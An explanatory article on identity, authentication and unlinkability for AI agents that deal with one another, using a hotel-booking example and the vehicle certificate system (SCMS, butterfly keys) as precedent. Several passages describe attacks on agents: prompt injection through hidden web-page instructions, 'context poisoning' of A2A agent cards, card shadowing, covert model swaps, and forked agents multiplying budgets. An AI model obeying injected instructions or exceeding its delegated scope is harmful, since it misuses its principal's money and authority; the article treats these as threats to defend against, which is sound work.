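# Authenticated and privacy-preserving identity for AI agents that deal with one another

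## The problem and its precedent in vehicles

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as searching, buying or negotiating. Increasingly, the other party is also an agent, built by a different developer for a person or company the first side has never met. Authenticated and privacy-preserving identity for AI agents is the set of techniques and institutions that would let these parties check each other's credentials, exclude cheaters and hold someone answerable for harm, without creating a record of everything each person's agents do. Most of the techniques are older than AI agents, and the most fully worked-out attempt to combine them is a certificate system for cars.

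A traveller might ask her AI agent, built by developer A, to book five nights in Lisbon. She is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. Over a week, the agent contacts its counterparties, the booking agents of 40 hotels, which all come from other developers. It gives them her dates and price ceiling, and mentions that she needs a step-free room because she is recovering from surgery. Then it books a room. A month later, one hotel alleges fraud because the agent got a company's negotiated rate that, the hotel says, the traveller had no right to.

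The example is slightly ahead of current practice. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) announced hotel booking inside AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The feature started in the United States with ten booking partners, and the hotel or booking platform remains the legal seller (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). Google also plans to adopt an open draft specification for such bookings (Southern, 2026, *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking*). Hospitality Today's *The machine shops the rate the guest just approves it* describes haggling between the traveller's agent and the hotel's as "still arriving, not arrived". But Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global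 standards* (2026) that agents already negotiate terms, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm who is on the other end.

The week in Lisbon yields four demands:

- Each hotel must be able to check that it is dealing with a valid agent. (The traveller's agent has the same need, since a fake hotel can take a deposit.)
- If the agent cheats, the other hotels must be able to shut it out.
- Someone with proper authority must be able to find a responsible person.
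- The 40 hotels must not be able to pool their records into a profile of the traveller.

The last demand is more important than decades of website tracking might suggest. A browsing history shows which pages someone opened, while an agent's requests can also contain the reasons. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, contrasts knowing that a person visited several airline sites with knowing that she told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single airline needs all of this information.

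### Keys, signatures and certificates

The tools for meeting the first demand start with a key pair, which is a private key and a public key that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. The vehicle system uses elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the private key is a very large whole number *a* and the public key is *A* = *aG*. Here *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve, and *aG* means *a* copies of *G* added together under a special rule for adding points. A computer can calculate *A* from *a* in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate *a* from *A*, although a sufficiently large quantum computer could do it.

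A program can compute a number called a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if a single digit of the price changes on the way. The signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but the message stays readable to others. If the traveller's agent signs an offer of €140 a night, the hotel can produce that offer in a dispute a month later.

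The hotel still doesn't know whose public key it has. A fraudster can generate a key pair in a moment and attach any name to it. A certificate addresses this by binding a public key to a name, a pseudonym or a right. It is a type of credential, which is a signed statement about its holder that others can check. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The device generates its own key pair and sends the public key over a secure channel to a certificate authority, which signs the certificate and sends it back. The private key never leaves the device. Any body that signs and hands out credentials is called an issuer.

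A hotel in Lisbon cannot know every issuer, so each issuer has its own certificate, signed by a higher authority, and so on up to a root authority whose public key the hotel's software already holds. The software checks every signature along that chain. The authorities, their rules and the certificates make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI. Browsers run the same check whenever they open a secure web page. Certificates are public and anybody can copy one, so the hotel's agent also sends a fresh random number for the traveller's agent to sign. Only the holder of the private key can produce that signature.

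This proves only that an issuer vouched for a key. The holder may still be dishonest, and the issuer may have made a mistake.

An ordinary certificate also fails to meet the fourth demand. The traveller's agent shows the same public key to 40 hotels, so the hotels can use it to match their records. Removing her name from the certificate changes little, because the key is a long number that appears nowhere else and works as well as a name for matching, and the one hotel where she checks in can supply the name. If the agent instead uses a fresh certificate for every hotel, the records no longer match on the key, but when one hotel reports fraud, the other 39 cannot recognise the agent they should refuse. A single cheat can also pass for 40 customers. Posing as many participants in this way is called a Sybil attack. Fresh certificates therefore reduce tracking but weaken the defences against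 cheating, and most of the techniques in this field exist to get around that conflict.

### Who could do the tracking

Hotels might build the profile by sharing their records, but other parties could build it too. The issuer knows which certificates it gave to whom, and if hotels must ask it whether each certificate is still valid, it also learns where the agent has been. Intermediaries such as the company that runs the agent, a booking platform or a network operator could also build the profile. So could the state, as issuer, as operator, or by ordering the others to hand over their records.

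A design may stop one of these but not another. Fresh certificates prevent tracking by hotels that pool their records, but not by a company that runs the agent on its own servers and sees every message. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from a talk in August 2026, describes two such failures. A single platform that keeps the whole ledger can attribute every action, but it also holds a complete history of its users. Attaching the principal's identity to each request instead creates a "distributed tracking mesh", in which every service along the way can track the principal. SpruceID also warns that a government agency that both issues agent credentials and operates the infrastructure would see every transaction. The diagnosis is sound, though SpruceID has a commercial interest in it because it sells digital identity systems to governments and favours credentials that agents carry in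 a wallet.

A Chinese national system, described by He, Shan and colleagues (2026) in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, protects against a different set of trackers. It conceals the principal from every business, including the platform and the counterparty. One government agency holds the person's verified identity and another holds the link to the agent, so neither can identify the person on its own. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state could do so by compelling both agencies. Whether the system counts as private depends on which tracker the user fears, so a claim that a system "preserves privacy" is hard to assess until its designers say whom it prevents from tracking the user.

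### Why vehicles are the precedent

Engineers faced this combination of demands in vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio. Each car broadcasts signed messages up to ten times a second, giving the time and its position, speed and recent path, so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Brecht and colleagues cite an estimate that such warnings could cut crashes among unimpaired drivers by 80%. A receiving car has to determine immediately whether to trust a message from a car it has never encountered, usually with no connection to anyone who could vouch for the sender.

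Every broadcast is also a location record that anyone with a receiver can collect. Since most private cars have a single registered owner, following the car means following a person. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS), the PKI designed for these messages in the United States, therefore had to protect drivers from roadside eavesdroppers and from its own staff, while letting cars reject bogus messages. It gives each car many short-lived certificates without real-world identifiers and divides the work of issuing them among separate organisations. Its designers planned for 300 million vehicles and about 300 billion certificates a year, though deployment was late and slow.

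The vehicle system fits the hotel example closely but not completely. Brecht and colleagues list four main uses for it: setting up devices, supplying certificates, reporting misbehaviour, and revoking a participant's credentials so that they stop being accepted before they expire. Agents also need a way to find a legally responsible person, which is not on the list.

The settings differ too:

| | Vehicles | AI agents |
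|---|---|---|
| Connection | Often offline | Usually online, since they deal with others over the internet |
| Private keys | In secure hardware inside the car | Often in software, where a copy of the agent may take the key along |
| Cost of one more participant | A car, or at least a certified device | Close to nothing |
| Typical claims | Position and speed, which others nearby can measure | Budget, authority or intent, which are hard to check |
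| Result of a false message | A needless warning to a driver | A completed booking or payment |

Brecht and colleagues note that if cars had to fetch new certificates often, the system could refuse a cheating car's next request and would not need to publish lists of revoked certificates. They rejected this approach because most cars cannot connect often enough, but an agent that is online all day can.

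The other rows are less encouraging. The SCMS design assumes secure hardware, which ties a set of certificates to a physical object, whereas agents, as He and colleagues observe, are cheap to create. The difference between the claims that cars and agents make may matter most. A neighbouring car's camera can contradict a car's false report that it is in the next lane, but a hotel has no comparable instrument for checking an agent's claim that its principal qualifies for a company rate. An issuer could sign a credential for that right, but no such fix exists yet for the agent's inner workings. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, finds that none of the emerging credential techniques can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or the product of manipulation.

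### How the question reached AI

Two papers from 2024, with the same lead author, brought identifiers for agents into AI governance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed marking an agent's outputs so that selected parties could tell whether an agent was involved and which one. For a request to a hotel's software, the mark could be a header. An "agent card" could add test results, the agent's permissions and the people behind it. In an example that resembles the Lisbon dispute, a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier in the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user, to investigate or shut the agent down.

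In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for single "instances", each roughly one chat session with one user. Their ID holds an identifier and a set of attributes, such as past incidents. It has to withstand an attacker who alters it in transit, forges one in another's name, or attaches a genuine ID to the wrong agent. For each case they suggest existing tools, including digital signatures. They also explain why access tokens, the strings that web services already give to software, are not enough. A hotel can cancel a misbehaving agent's token, but other hotels don't use that token, so the agent can still deal with them.

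Both papers acknowledge the risk to privacy. Chan and colleagues write in the visibility paper that if agents take over much of what people do, data about agents becomes "tantamount to information about the users", and that agents are easier to watch than humans because everything they do passes through their deployers. The paper on IDs adds that a deployer's table of IDs and user accounts could leak or end up with an overreaching government, and that outsiders could log an ID wherever it appears, just as websites use cookies to track people. It recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, with access still open to agents that have no ID.

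The remedies in the two papers mostly govern who may read which details and do less about the identifier itself. If the traveller's agent spends its week in one session, it shows the same identifier to all 40 hotels. Splitting the work among sub-agents would give each a new ID, but the paper on IDs suggests linking those IDs to the parent agent so that investigators can catch someone who runs a scam through many sub-agents. Any hotel that can read the links can also use them to tell that the sub-agents share a parent.

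Work since then has leaned towards identification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", under which others could establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. He and colleagues, who credit Chan's group with setting out the privacy drawbacks, report that "no anonymous agents" is now a baseline in industry practice. *AgentDID* (2026), a design for agents that manage their own identities, leaves privacy to future work but acknowledges that repeated checks by several parties can expose an agent's patterns of behaviour. Flanagan, writing after a November 2026 meeting of the internet's main standards body, questions the need for identification because a service can often establish that an agent is authorised to do something without learning who authorised it.

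## Authentication: what an agent can prove about itself

People who call an agent "verified" can mean at least five different things:

- It holds a certain private key.
- It acts for a certain principal.
- That principal authorised this particular action.
- A certain developer or operator runs it.
- A certain model, program or state is running.

These can be proved separately. Flanagan points out, for example, that a service can check authorisation without learning identity. In the Lisbon dispute, if the traveller says she never asked for a company rate, proof that her agent's key signed the request doesn't contradict her.

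### What supports each claim

The easiest thing for an agent to prove is that it holds a key, since a valid signature on the hotel's random number is enough. But the hotel doesn't learn how many copies of the key exist or what is holding it, which could be a person at a laptop.

To show that it acts for the traveller, the agent needs a statement from someone who can confirm it, such as the traveller herself, signing with her own key, or a company where she has an account. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which link a car to an entry in a registry. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the hotel could learn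 only that a real person is responsible. However, a binding is only as reliable as the initial identity check, and some online services know their users only by a pseudonym.

An agent that acts for someone may still exceed its instructions. A delegation credential shows what the agent is permitted to do. It is a signed statement that names the agent's key and limits what it may do, with whom, at what price and until when. These limits, called the scope, are usually much less detailed than the instructions. A scope of "may book hotels" permits a noisy room next to the airport, and does not specify whether the traveller wanted her agent to ask for her employer's rate. *AI Identity* notes that OAuth, the web's usual system for granting software limited access to an account, has no mapping between its scopes and an agent's capabilities.

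Proof of who runs an agent usually starts from a domain name. An authority asks the applicant to place a certain value in the domain's records or on its website, and issues a certificate if the value appears. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) illustrate the limits of this check in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft specification for naming agents. In their example, a payment agent is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has registered a similar-looking domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. The certificate shows that the attacker controls that domain, but not whether the domain belongs to the supplier. It also does not show who wrote the agent's software, since the party that controls a domain may run a program that someone else developed.

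The hardest thing for an agent to prove is which model it is running. An issuer can test a model, compute a hash of its weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and put both results in a credential. But a hotel that receives the credential a month later has no evidence that the same weights are producing the answers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. Secure hardware could help by measuring the program as it loads and signing the measurement. The paper's design leaves out such hardware so that it works widely, and instead tries to detect the swap from changes in behaviour. Even an accurate measurement wouldn't show what the agent will do, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

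Chan and colleagues use "certification" for claims about an agent's operation, behaviour or properties, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. An agent ID can combine an identifier, bound identities and certifications in any way. An ID with no identity binding lets 40 hotels recognise an agent but does not identify anyone they could sue. The traveller would prefer an identity binding that an intermediary keeps private and no identifier shared across the hotels.

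### A handshake, message by message

*AI Identity* finds that no single standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity, so a full introduction between two agents from different developers has to combine several mechanisms. One possible sequence adds a random challenge and a delegation credential to the mutual handshake from Courtney and colleagues, in which each side presents a certificate. The traveller's agent has the private key *a* and the public key *A*. The traveller has her own private key *p* and public key *P*.

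1. The traveller's agent connects and sends a fresh random number, *r*₁.
2. The hotel's agent returns its certificate, the chain up to a root authority, its signature on *r*₁, and a random number of its own, *r*₂. The traveller's agent checks the chain, the signature and the domain name.
3. The traveller's agent sends its certificate, which contains *A*, and the chain above it.
4. It signs both random numbers together with the hotel's domain name: *s* = Sign(*a*; *r*₁, *r*₂, hotel). The hotel checks *s* with *A*.
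5. It sends the delegation credential, which the traveller signed in advance: *D* = Sign(*p*; *A*, scope, expiry). The hotel checks the signature with *P* and confirms that *D* names the same key *A* that produced *s*.
6. It sends a signed request for five nights at €140. The hotel checks that the request falls within the scope and that nothing has expired, then answers with an offer and a session number.

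Each detail blocks a particular fraud. An eavesdropper can't replay an old answer because *r*₂ is new. Including the hotel's name in *s* stops a fake hotel from passing the real hotel's challenge to the agent and using the signed answer to pose as the agent. Comparing the keys stops a thief from attaching somebody else's permission to his own certificate. The hotel also needs a reason to believe *P* belongs to a real customer, so a bank or identity provider would have to vouch for that key.

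The hotel now has good evidence about the key, the principal and the permission. It has also collected several things by which to recognise the agent:

| Field | Can the hotel recognise the agent by it next time? |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | No, both sides generate new ones |
| Agent's public key, name and certificate serial number | Yes, any one of them is enough |
| Issuer and certificate chain | Only as one of that issuer's customers |
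| Signature *s* | Yes, by testing it against public keys on file |
| Traveller's public key *P* | Yes, even if she switches to another agent |
| Scope | Often, if the combination of dates, price and room type is unusual |
| Expiry time | Sometimes, if it is exact to the second and the agent reuses the credential |
| Session number | Yes, if the agent presents it again |

One unchanged field is enough for a match. An agent that uses a new key for every hotel also needs a new delegation credential for every key, and if the traveller signs all 40 credentials with *p*, the hotels can match on *P*. An identity provider could instead state that one of its customers authorised the key *A*, without saying which one. This hides her from the hotels, but the provider knows every key she uses. Cryptographic proofs that hide the holder can also reduce what the provider learns.

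### What the current schemes prove

Chan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found nothing for dealings between agents comparable to the systems for authenticating users. Several protocols and drafts now exist, and they differ in what they let an agent prove about itself.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol from Google that agents use to delegate tasks to one another. An agent that offers a service publishes an agent card, a file with its address, skills and accepted login methods, and its provider may sign the card. The signing software first puts the text into a standard form, with fixed order and spacing, so that the signer and anyone checking the signature work on identical bytes. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) stresses that the signature protects the card from tampering but doesn't establish whether the organisation behind the key should be given work.

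Ghumare describes two attacks. In "shadowing", a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address where clients send tasks. A client that checks the signature against the key it expects will detect the fake. In "context poisoning", the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the client's model. A signature doesn't prevent this if the signer wrote the instructions.

The card describes only the agent that offers the service. It can protect the traveller from a fake hotel, but her own agent has to log in by one of the methods the card lists. Usable cards are rare. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that published a card in August, and a standard client could read the cards of ten of them.

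The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, uses OAuth for authorization, though developers may leave authorization out. In MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the agent's software first sends a server a request without credentials. The server rejects the request and directs the software to an authorization server. The software opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the software receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request. Each token works for one server and a limited scope, and a server must reject tokens meant for other servers.

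A valid token is therefore evidence that someone in control of an account approved this access. It is weaker evidence of who is making the request, because anyone who holds the token can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate, and recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage. The software may also identify itself by a web address that holds its description. That address can be the same for all users, so it identifies the program but reveals little about the person using it. The description alone can't stop one program on the user's computer from impersonating another.

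Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, concludes that the July revision clarified established OAuth practice without adding fundamentally new concepts. That practice suits a person with an account and a browser, but the Lisbon traveller would normally have to approve access at each of 40 hotels she has never dealt with. It does give her some privacy, because each hotel receives a different token and two hotels can't match them, though they may still be able to match the accounts behind the tokens.

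Large operators also use workload identity to tell their own running programs apart. *AI Identity* rates it the most mature of the authentication options. In SPIFFE, the main framework, a local authority inspects properties of a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate, and these certificates can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, works on workload identity across clouds. Both *AI Identity* and Ramil and colleagues point out that such a certificate authenticates the container, not the model inside it.

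The IETF also has a standard for signing individual web requests. The sender signs selected parts of a request, and the website checks the signature with the sender's public key. If an agent company publishes that key on its own domain, the hotel learns that the company sent the request, but not on whose behalf.

ANS offers stronger evidence about the operator. A registration authority checks control of the domain, issues an identity certificate for a name that combines the domain with a version number, and records the registration in a log that exposes any later alteration. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of verification. At the bronze level, a client checks only the certificate. At silver, it also compares a fingerprint in the domain's records, and at gold it also requires proof that the registration is in the log. Every change to the software requires a new version and a new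 certificate.

A gold check shows which version the operator declared, and when. The operator could be running something else, and the draft lists proof of the running code as future work. A separate delegation token carries a person's authorisation, and the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, leaves applications to decide what an authenticated agent may do.

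In a public deployment of ANS, anybody can read an agent's registration history. A supplier has little reason to object to this for its invoicing agent, but a traveller whose agent is registered under her own domain would be showing every hotel the same permanent identifier. If her agent instead shared one name under its developer's domain with all the other customers' agents, the name would reveal much less, but a hotel couldn't use it to refuse one dishonest customer without refusing them all.

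ANS registrations may also include a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard number for organisations. Anyone can copy this public number, so a company can use the vLEI, a signed digital version, to prove that the number is its own. This is useful when the principal is a business, but not much help to a private traveller.

*AgentDID* makes the most ambitious attempt to verify an agent's running state. The agent's controller registers an identifier on a blockchain and gives the agent a key for everyday signing. Changing the record requires a separate administrative key. Issuers then check which model the agent uses, try out its declared tools and run benchmarks. To check the model, an issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's developer has built into its text.

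When two agents meet, the verifier checks the credentials with a random challenge and can add two tests of the agent's current state. In the readiness probe, the verifier sets a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a text, fetching the date with one tool and computing a hash with another. In the context check, it asks the agent for a signed hash of the conversation so far and compares it with a hash of its own copy.

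These tests show less than the term "state verification" suggests. The design runs the watermark test only when an issuer grants the credential, so a later swap of models can go unnoticed. An agent could pass the readiness probe by forwarding the task to a more capable agent, since the verifier sees only outward behavior. The context check can cover only text that both sides have, which excludes the principal's private instructions and anything the agent read elsewhere. The security proof treats a false context hash as a forged signature, but the threat model allows an attacker to control the agent, and that attacker can have it sign the hash of a saved transcript with its genuine key. The tests are better suited to finding agents that are overloaded or have lost their memory than dishonest ones.

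| Scheme | What a successful check shows | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | The holder of a key signed this description | Provider, address, skills, login methods |
| OAuth in MCP | An authorization server granted access to this server within this scope | Scope, and often the user's account |
| Workload identity | A recognised process is running on a recognised platform | Name of the workload and its operator |
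| Signed web request | The holder of a published key signed this request | Usually the operator |
| ANS | The key belongs to a version registered under this domain | Domain, version, registration history |
| vLEI | A recognised issuer vouches for this organisation | The organisation's legal identity |
| Delegation token | Its signer gave this agent this scope | Scope, and often the principal |
| *AgentDID* | The agent has its key, passed past tests and responds now | Lasting identifier and chosen credentials |

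### Copied keys and hijacked agents

If someone copies the agent's private key, both copies pass every signature check above. *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce one instance per identity without tying the identity to hardware. A security chip that signs on request and never releases the key prevents copying, but its owner can still rent out the identity by keeping the chip at home, accepting a stranger's challenges over the internet and selling the signatures. A fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the owner can sign it in time. The hotel then believes it is dealing with one customer when it is dealing with a dozen. The more promising remedies discourage renting by limiting how often a credential works or by giving its owner something to lose.

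Hijacking is worse, because the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Suppose the traveller's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to claim a certain company's rate. The agent may comply, because language models don't reliably separate the text they are reading from the instructions they should follow. This is called prompt injection. The hotel's checks all succeed, because the key, principal, operator and model all match the credentials.

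A narrow scope helps most here. If the delegation credential permits one hotel booking in Lisbon for up to €700, the attacker can waste at most €700 of the traveller's money. Another defence is to ask the traveller for approval. A2A lets an agent pause a task until someone supplies a credential or approval, though Ghumare emphasises that the pause itself authorises nothing. The approval should also reach the agent through a channel outside the chain of agents, because intermediaries in the chain could read any credential it contains. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could afterwards certify that an injection took place, which might support undoing the transaction.

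### Sub-agents and forks

To save time, the traveller's agent might start five sub-agents and give them all its own key. The hotels would see a single participant. If one sub-agent misbehaved, nobody could tell from the signatures which one it was, and cancelling the key would stop all five. According to *AI Identity*, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services), and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

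Separate keys solve the attribution problem. The traveller signs *D*₁ = Sign(*p*; *A*, *S*₁) for the parent, and the parent signs *D*₂ = Sign(*a*; *B*, *S*₂) for a sub-agent with the public key *B*. A hotel checks both signatures and checks that every action in the scope *S*₂ is also in *S*₁, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it has. According to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed standard verifies such chains over several steps. Because the chain contains *A*, it also shows hotels that the sub-agents share a parent, as linked IDs do.

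Even a correct chain doesn't protect a budget. A parent that may spend €700 can sign five credentials for €700 each. Each is within the parent's limit, but together they allow €3,500.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies the same problem in agents that rewrite their own software. For example, an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units might make two improved versions of itself. If each version passes an individual check and inherits the original's permissions, the pair can spend 200. Permissions can also combine to allow something nobody authorised. If one version is allowed to read sensitive data and the other to send messages to outsiders, together they might be able to leak the data.

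When an agent is rolled back to an earlier version, the restored code is identical to the old code, so a system that identifies agents by a hash of their code may also restore a budget the agent has already spent or a permission someone has withdrawn. Zhu and Wang therefore separate the code from the authority to act. They give each new version a fresh sequence number and a record of its parent, and they keep the accounts in a ledger outside the agents. When an agent forks, the ledger divides the remaining budget among the new versions and deactivates the original in the same step, so that a crash can't leave both old and new versions able to spend it. A rolled-back agent counts as a new agent and recovers none of the money.

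In tests, two implementations each gave the expected answer in all 32 cases, and an independent checker rejected all 28 records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The tests were small and the prototype doesn't authenticate its callers, but the results show that software can apply the rules consistently. The larger obstacle is that the proofs assume every payment passes through a gatekeeper that consults the ledger. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but forty unrelated hotels would need a payment provider or another shared intermediary, which would hold much of the central record that the traveller wanted to avoid.

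ANS handles versions more loosely. To return to old code, an operator registers it under a new version number and revokes the faulty version, which fits Zhu and Wang's rule. During an ordinary update, however, the old and new versions are both active, and the registration authority sets no date for retiring the old one. This overlap is harmless for a name but becomes risky if an application attaches a spending limit to each version.

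### Why an authenticated agent may still cheat

A swindler can hold a key, control a domain and run exactly the model that the credential describes. *AgentDID* cites an analysis of A2A by the security firm Trustwave, in which a malicious agent exaggerates its abilities on its card and attracts other agents' tasks without breaking any identity check. Courtney and colleagues therefore treat identity as only the bottom layer of trust, with outside audits above it and a record of past behaviour on top. Authentication links the audits and the record to a particular agent.

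Audits can mislead too. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. In a 2009 study they cite, sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because of adverse selection, since dubious sites have more to gain from a seal. Chan and colleagues also warn against certifying properties that nobody knows how to establish, such as a useful bound on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

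The other party can often check an agent's work instead of checking the agent itself. Chan and colleagues give the example of code, which a customer can run to see whether it is correct. Similarly, a hotel that is paid in advance may need to know very little about the agent that paid. But payment doesn't prove that the agent is entitled to a company rate, so the agent still needs a credential for that entitlement.

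## Unlinkability: how vehicles sign under changing names

Unlinkability means that an observer who sees two actions cannot tell whether they came from the same participant. If an agent shows the same public key to 40 hotels, its actions at those hotels can be linked.

Unlinkability is easily confused with pseudonymity, anonymity and secrecy of content. Pseudonymity means acting under a name other than one's own, so an agent that shows every hotel the same nameless certificate is pseudonymous but still linkable. Anonymity means that an observer cannot tell which member of a group acted. An agent whose actions can be linked rarely stays anonymous, because one disclosure, such as the traveller showing a passport at check-in, attaches a name to the whole history. Secrecy of content means that outsiders cannot read the messages. Agents usually have this, since web traffic is encrypted, but it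 doesn't protect the traveller from the hotels, which are the intended readers. Cars, by contrast, broadcast safety messages that anyone in range can read, so their privacy depends on how hard it is to link one message to another.

Brecht and colleagues write that unlinkability is "not a binary property" of the vehicle system. In their informal definition, the further apart two transmissions are in time and space, the harder it should be to tell that one car sent both. Someone who records every message can follow a car by connecting its reported positions, whatever certificates it uses. The designers wanted to defeat a weaker eavesdropper who has receivers in two distant places, and to avoid making drivers easier to track than they already were.

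Changing certificates often protects a driver from that eavesdropper, but not from the issuer, which could keep a list of every certificate it gave to each car. The SCMS therefore splits the work of issuing certificates among several organisations so that none of them has such a list.

### How a car gets its certificates

1. **Enrolment.** Before a car joins the system, an enrolment authority confirms that its radio unit is of an approved type and issues an enrolment certificate. This works like a passport. The car uses it to request other certificates and never broadcasts it.
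2. **Request.** The car prepares one short request for pseudonym certificates, signs it with its enrolment key and encrypts it for the registration authority. It sends the request through a proxy, which replaces the car's network address with its own.
3. **Checking and shuffling.** The registration authority decrypts the request, checks the enrolment certificate and makes sure that the car hasn't already asked. It then turns the request into many requests for single certificates and shuffles them with those of other cars. The proof-of-concept system shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.
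4. **Signing.** The pseudonym certificate authority receives the single requests in shuffled order. It creates and signs a certificate for each, encrypts it so that only the car can read it, and returns it to the registration authority.
5. **Collection.** The registration authority sorts the encrypted certificates by car and bundles them by week. The car downloads the bundles when it has a connection.

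Two linkage authorities also take part. Each supplies half of a number that goes into every certificate and later makes revocation efficient.

| Organisation | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The car's network address | The contents of the request |
| Registration authority | The enrolment certificate, and which requests came from one car | The car's network address and the finished certificates |
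| Pseudonym certificate authority | Every finished certificate | Which car receives it, and which certificates belong together |
| Each linkage authority | Its own half of the linkage numbers | The other half |

The shuffle works better with more cars in it. A car ordering three years' supply needs 3,120 certificates, so if the limit of 10,000 counts requests for single certificates, three new cars nearly fill a shuffle. The certificate authority could then guess that two certificates from the same shuffle belonged to the same car and be right about one time in three.

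The division protects drivers only if the organisations don't share their records. Several pairs could defeat it:

- The registration authority and the certificate authority could work out which certificates went to which car.
- The certificate authority and one linkage authority could group all the certificates of a car.
- The two linkage authorities could combine their halves and recognise a car's certificates on the road.
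- The proxy and the registration authority could tell where a particular car connects from.

Brecht and colleagues require separate organisations for each of these pairs. They also keep the misbehaviour authority, which investigates cheating, separate from the others so that it can't get around the limits on its enquiries. They don't require the registration authority to be separate from a single linkage authority, because the linkage authorities encrypt their halves for the certificate authority.

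Cryptography cannot stop two companies from merging or a court from ordering both to hand over their files. The rules in North America are also looser than the design. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from an automotive industry association, reported that the United States and Canada had no commonly accepted certificate policy. 5GAA's own draft lets one participant hold several roles unless a rule prohibits it. The draft allows such rules where duties conflict, but a driver's privacy then depends on how someone writes and audits them.

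### Butterfly keys

The SCMS gives a car thousands of certificates by using butterfly keys, which let the issuers derive any number of public keys from one request, while only the car can calculate the private keys. The car therefore doesn't have to generate thousands of key pairs and upload the public keys, which would be slow with a small processor and a poor connection.

The method relies on the elliptic-curve identity *xG* + *yG* = (*x* + *y*)*G*. Anyone can therefore shift a public key by any number they choose without learning the private key, and the owner can apply the same shift to the private key.

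1. The car chooses a secret number *a* and calculates *A* = *aG*, the caterpillar key. It sends *A* to the registration authority with an expansion function *f*, which turns a counter *i* into a random-looking number.
2. For each certificate, the registration authority calculates a cocoon key, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*, and sends it to the certificate authority.
3. The certificate authority picks a fresh random number *c*(*i*) and adds *c*(*i*)*G*. The result, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* + *c*(*i*)*G*, is the butterfly key that goes into the certificate.
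4. The car receives *c*(*i*) with the certificate and calculates the private key, *a* + *f*(*i*) + *c*(*i*).

The keys match because *G* multiplied by that private key gives exactly the point in the certificate. A toy example with arithmetic modulo 101 shows what each party can see:

| | Certificate 1 | Certificate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar key *A*, from the car's secret *a* = 17 | 17*G* | 17*G* |
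| Registration authority adds *f*(*i*) | 30 | 58 |
| Cocoon key | 47*G* | 75*G* |
| Certificate authority adds *c*(*i*) | 44 | 9 |
| Public key in the certificate | 91*G* | 84*G* |
| Private key, known only to the car | 91 | 84 |

The other parties see 17*G* only as a point on the curve. They could find the 17 by trial and error among 101 possibilities, but a real curve has about 2²⁵⁶, which is too many to try.

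The registration authority can tell that 47*G* and 75*G* belong to one car, but it can't link them to the 91*G* and 84*G* in the certificates used on the road, because it doesn't have the 44 and the 9 that the certificate authority added. The certificate authority made 91*G* from 47*G* and 84*G* from 75*G*, but it received both cocoon keys among thousands of others, and without the 30 and the 58 it can't tell that they came from the same point.

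If the two authorities pool their numbers, they can subtract 30 + 44 = 74 from the first key and 58 + 9 = 67 from the second. Both subtractions give 17*G*, which shows that the certificates belong to the same car, so the driver loses privacy. The authorities still can't forge the car's signature because they don't have the number 17.

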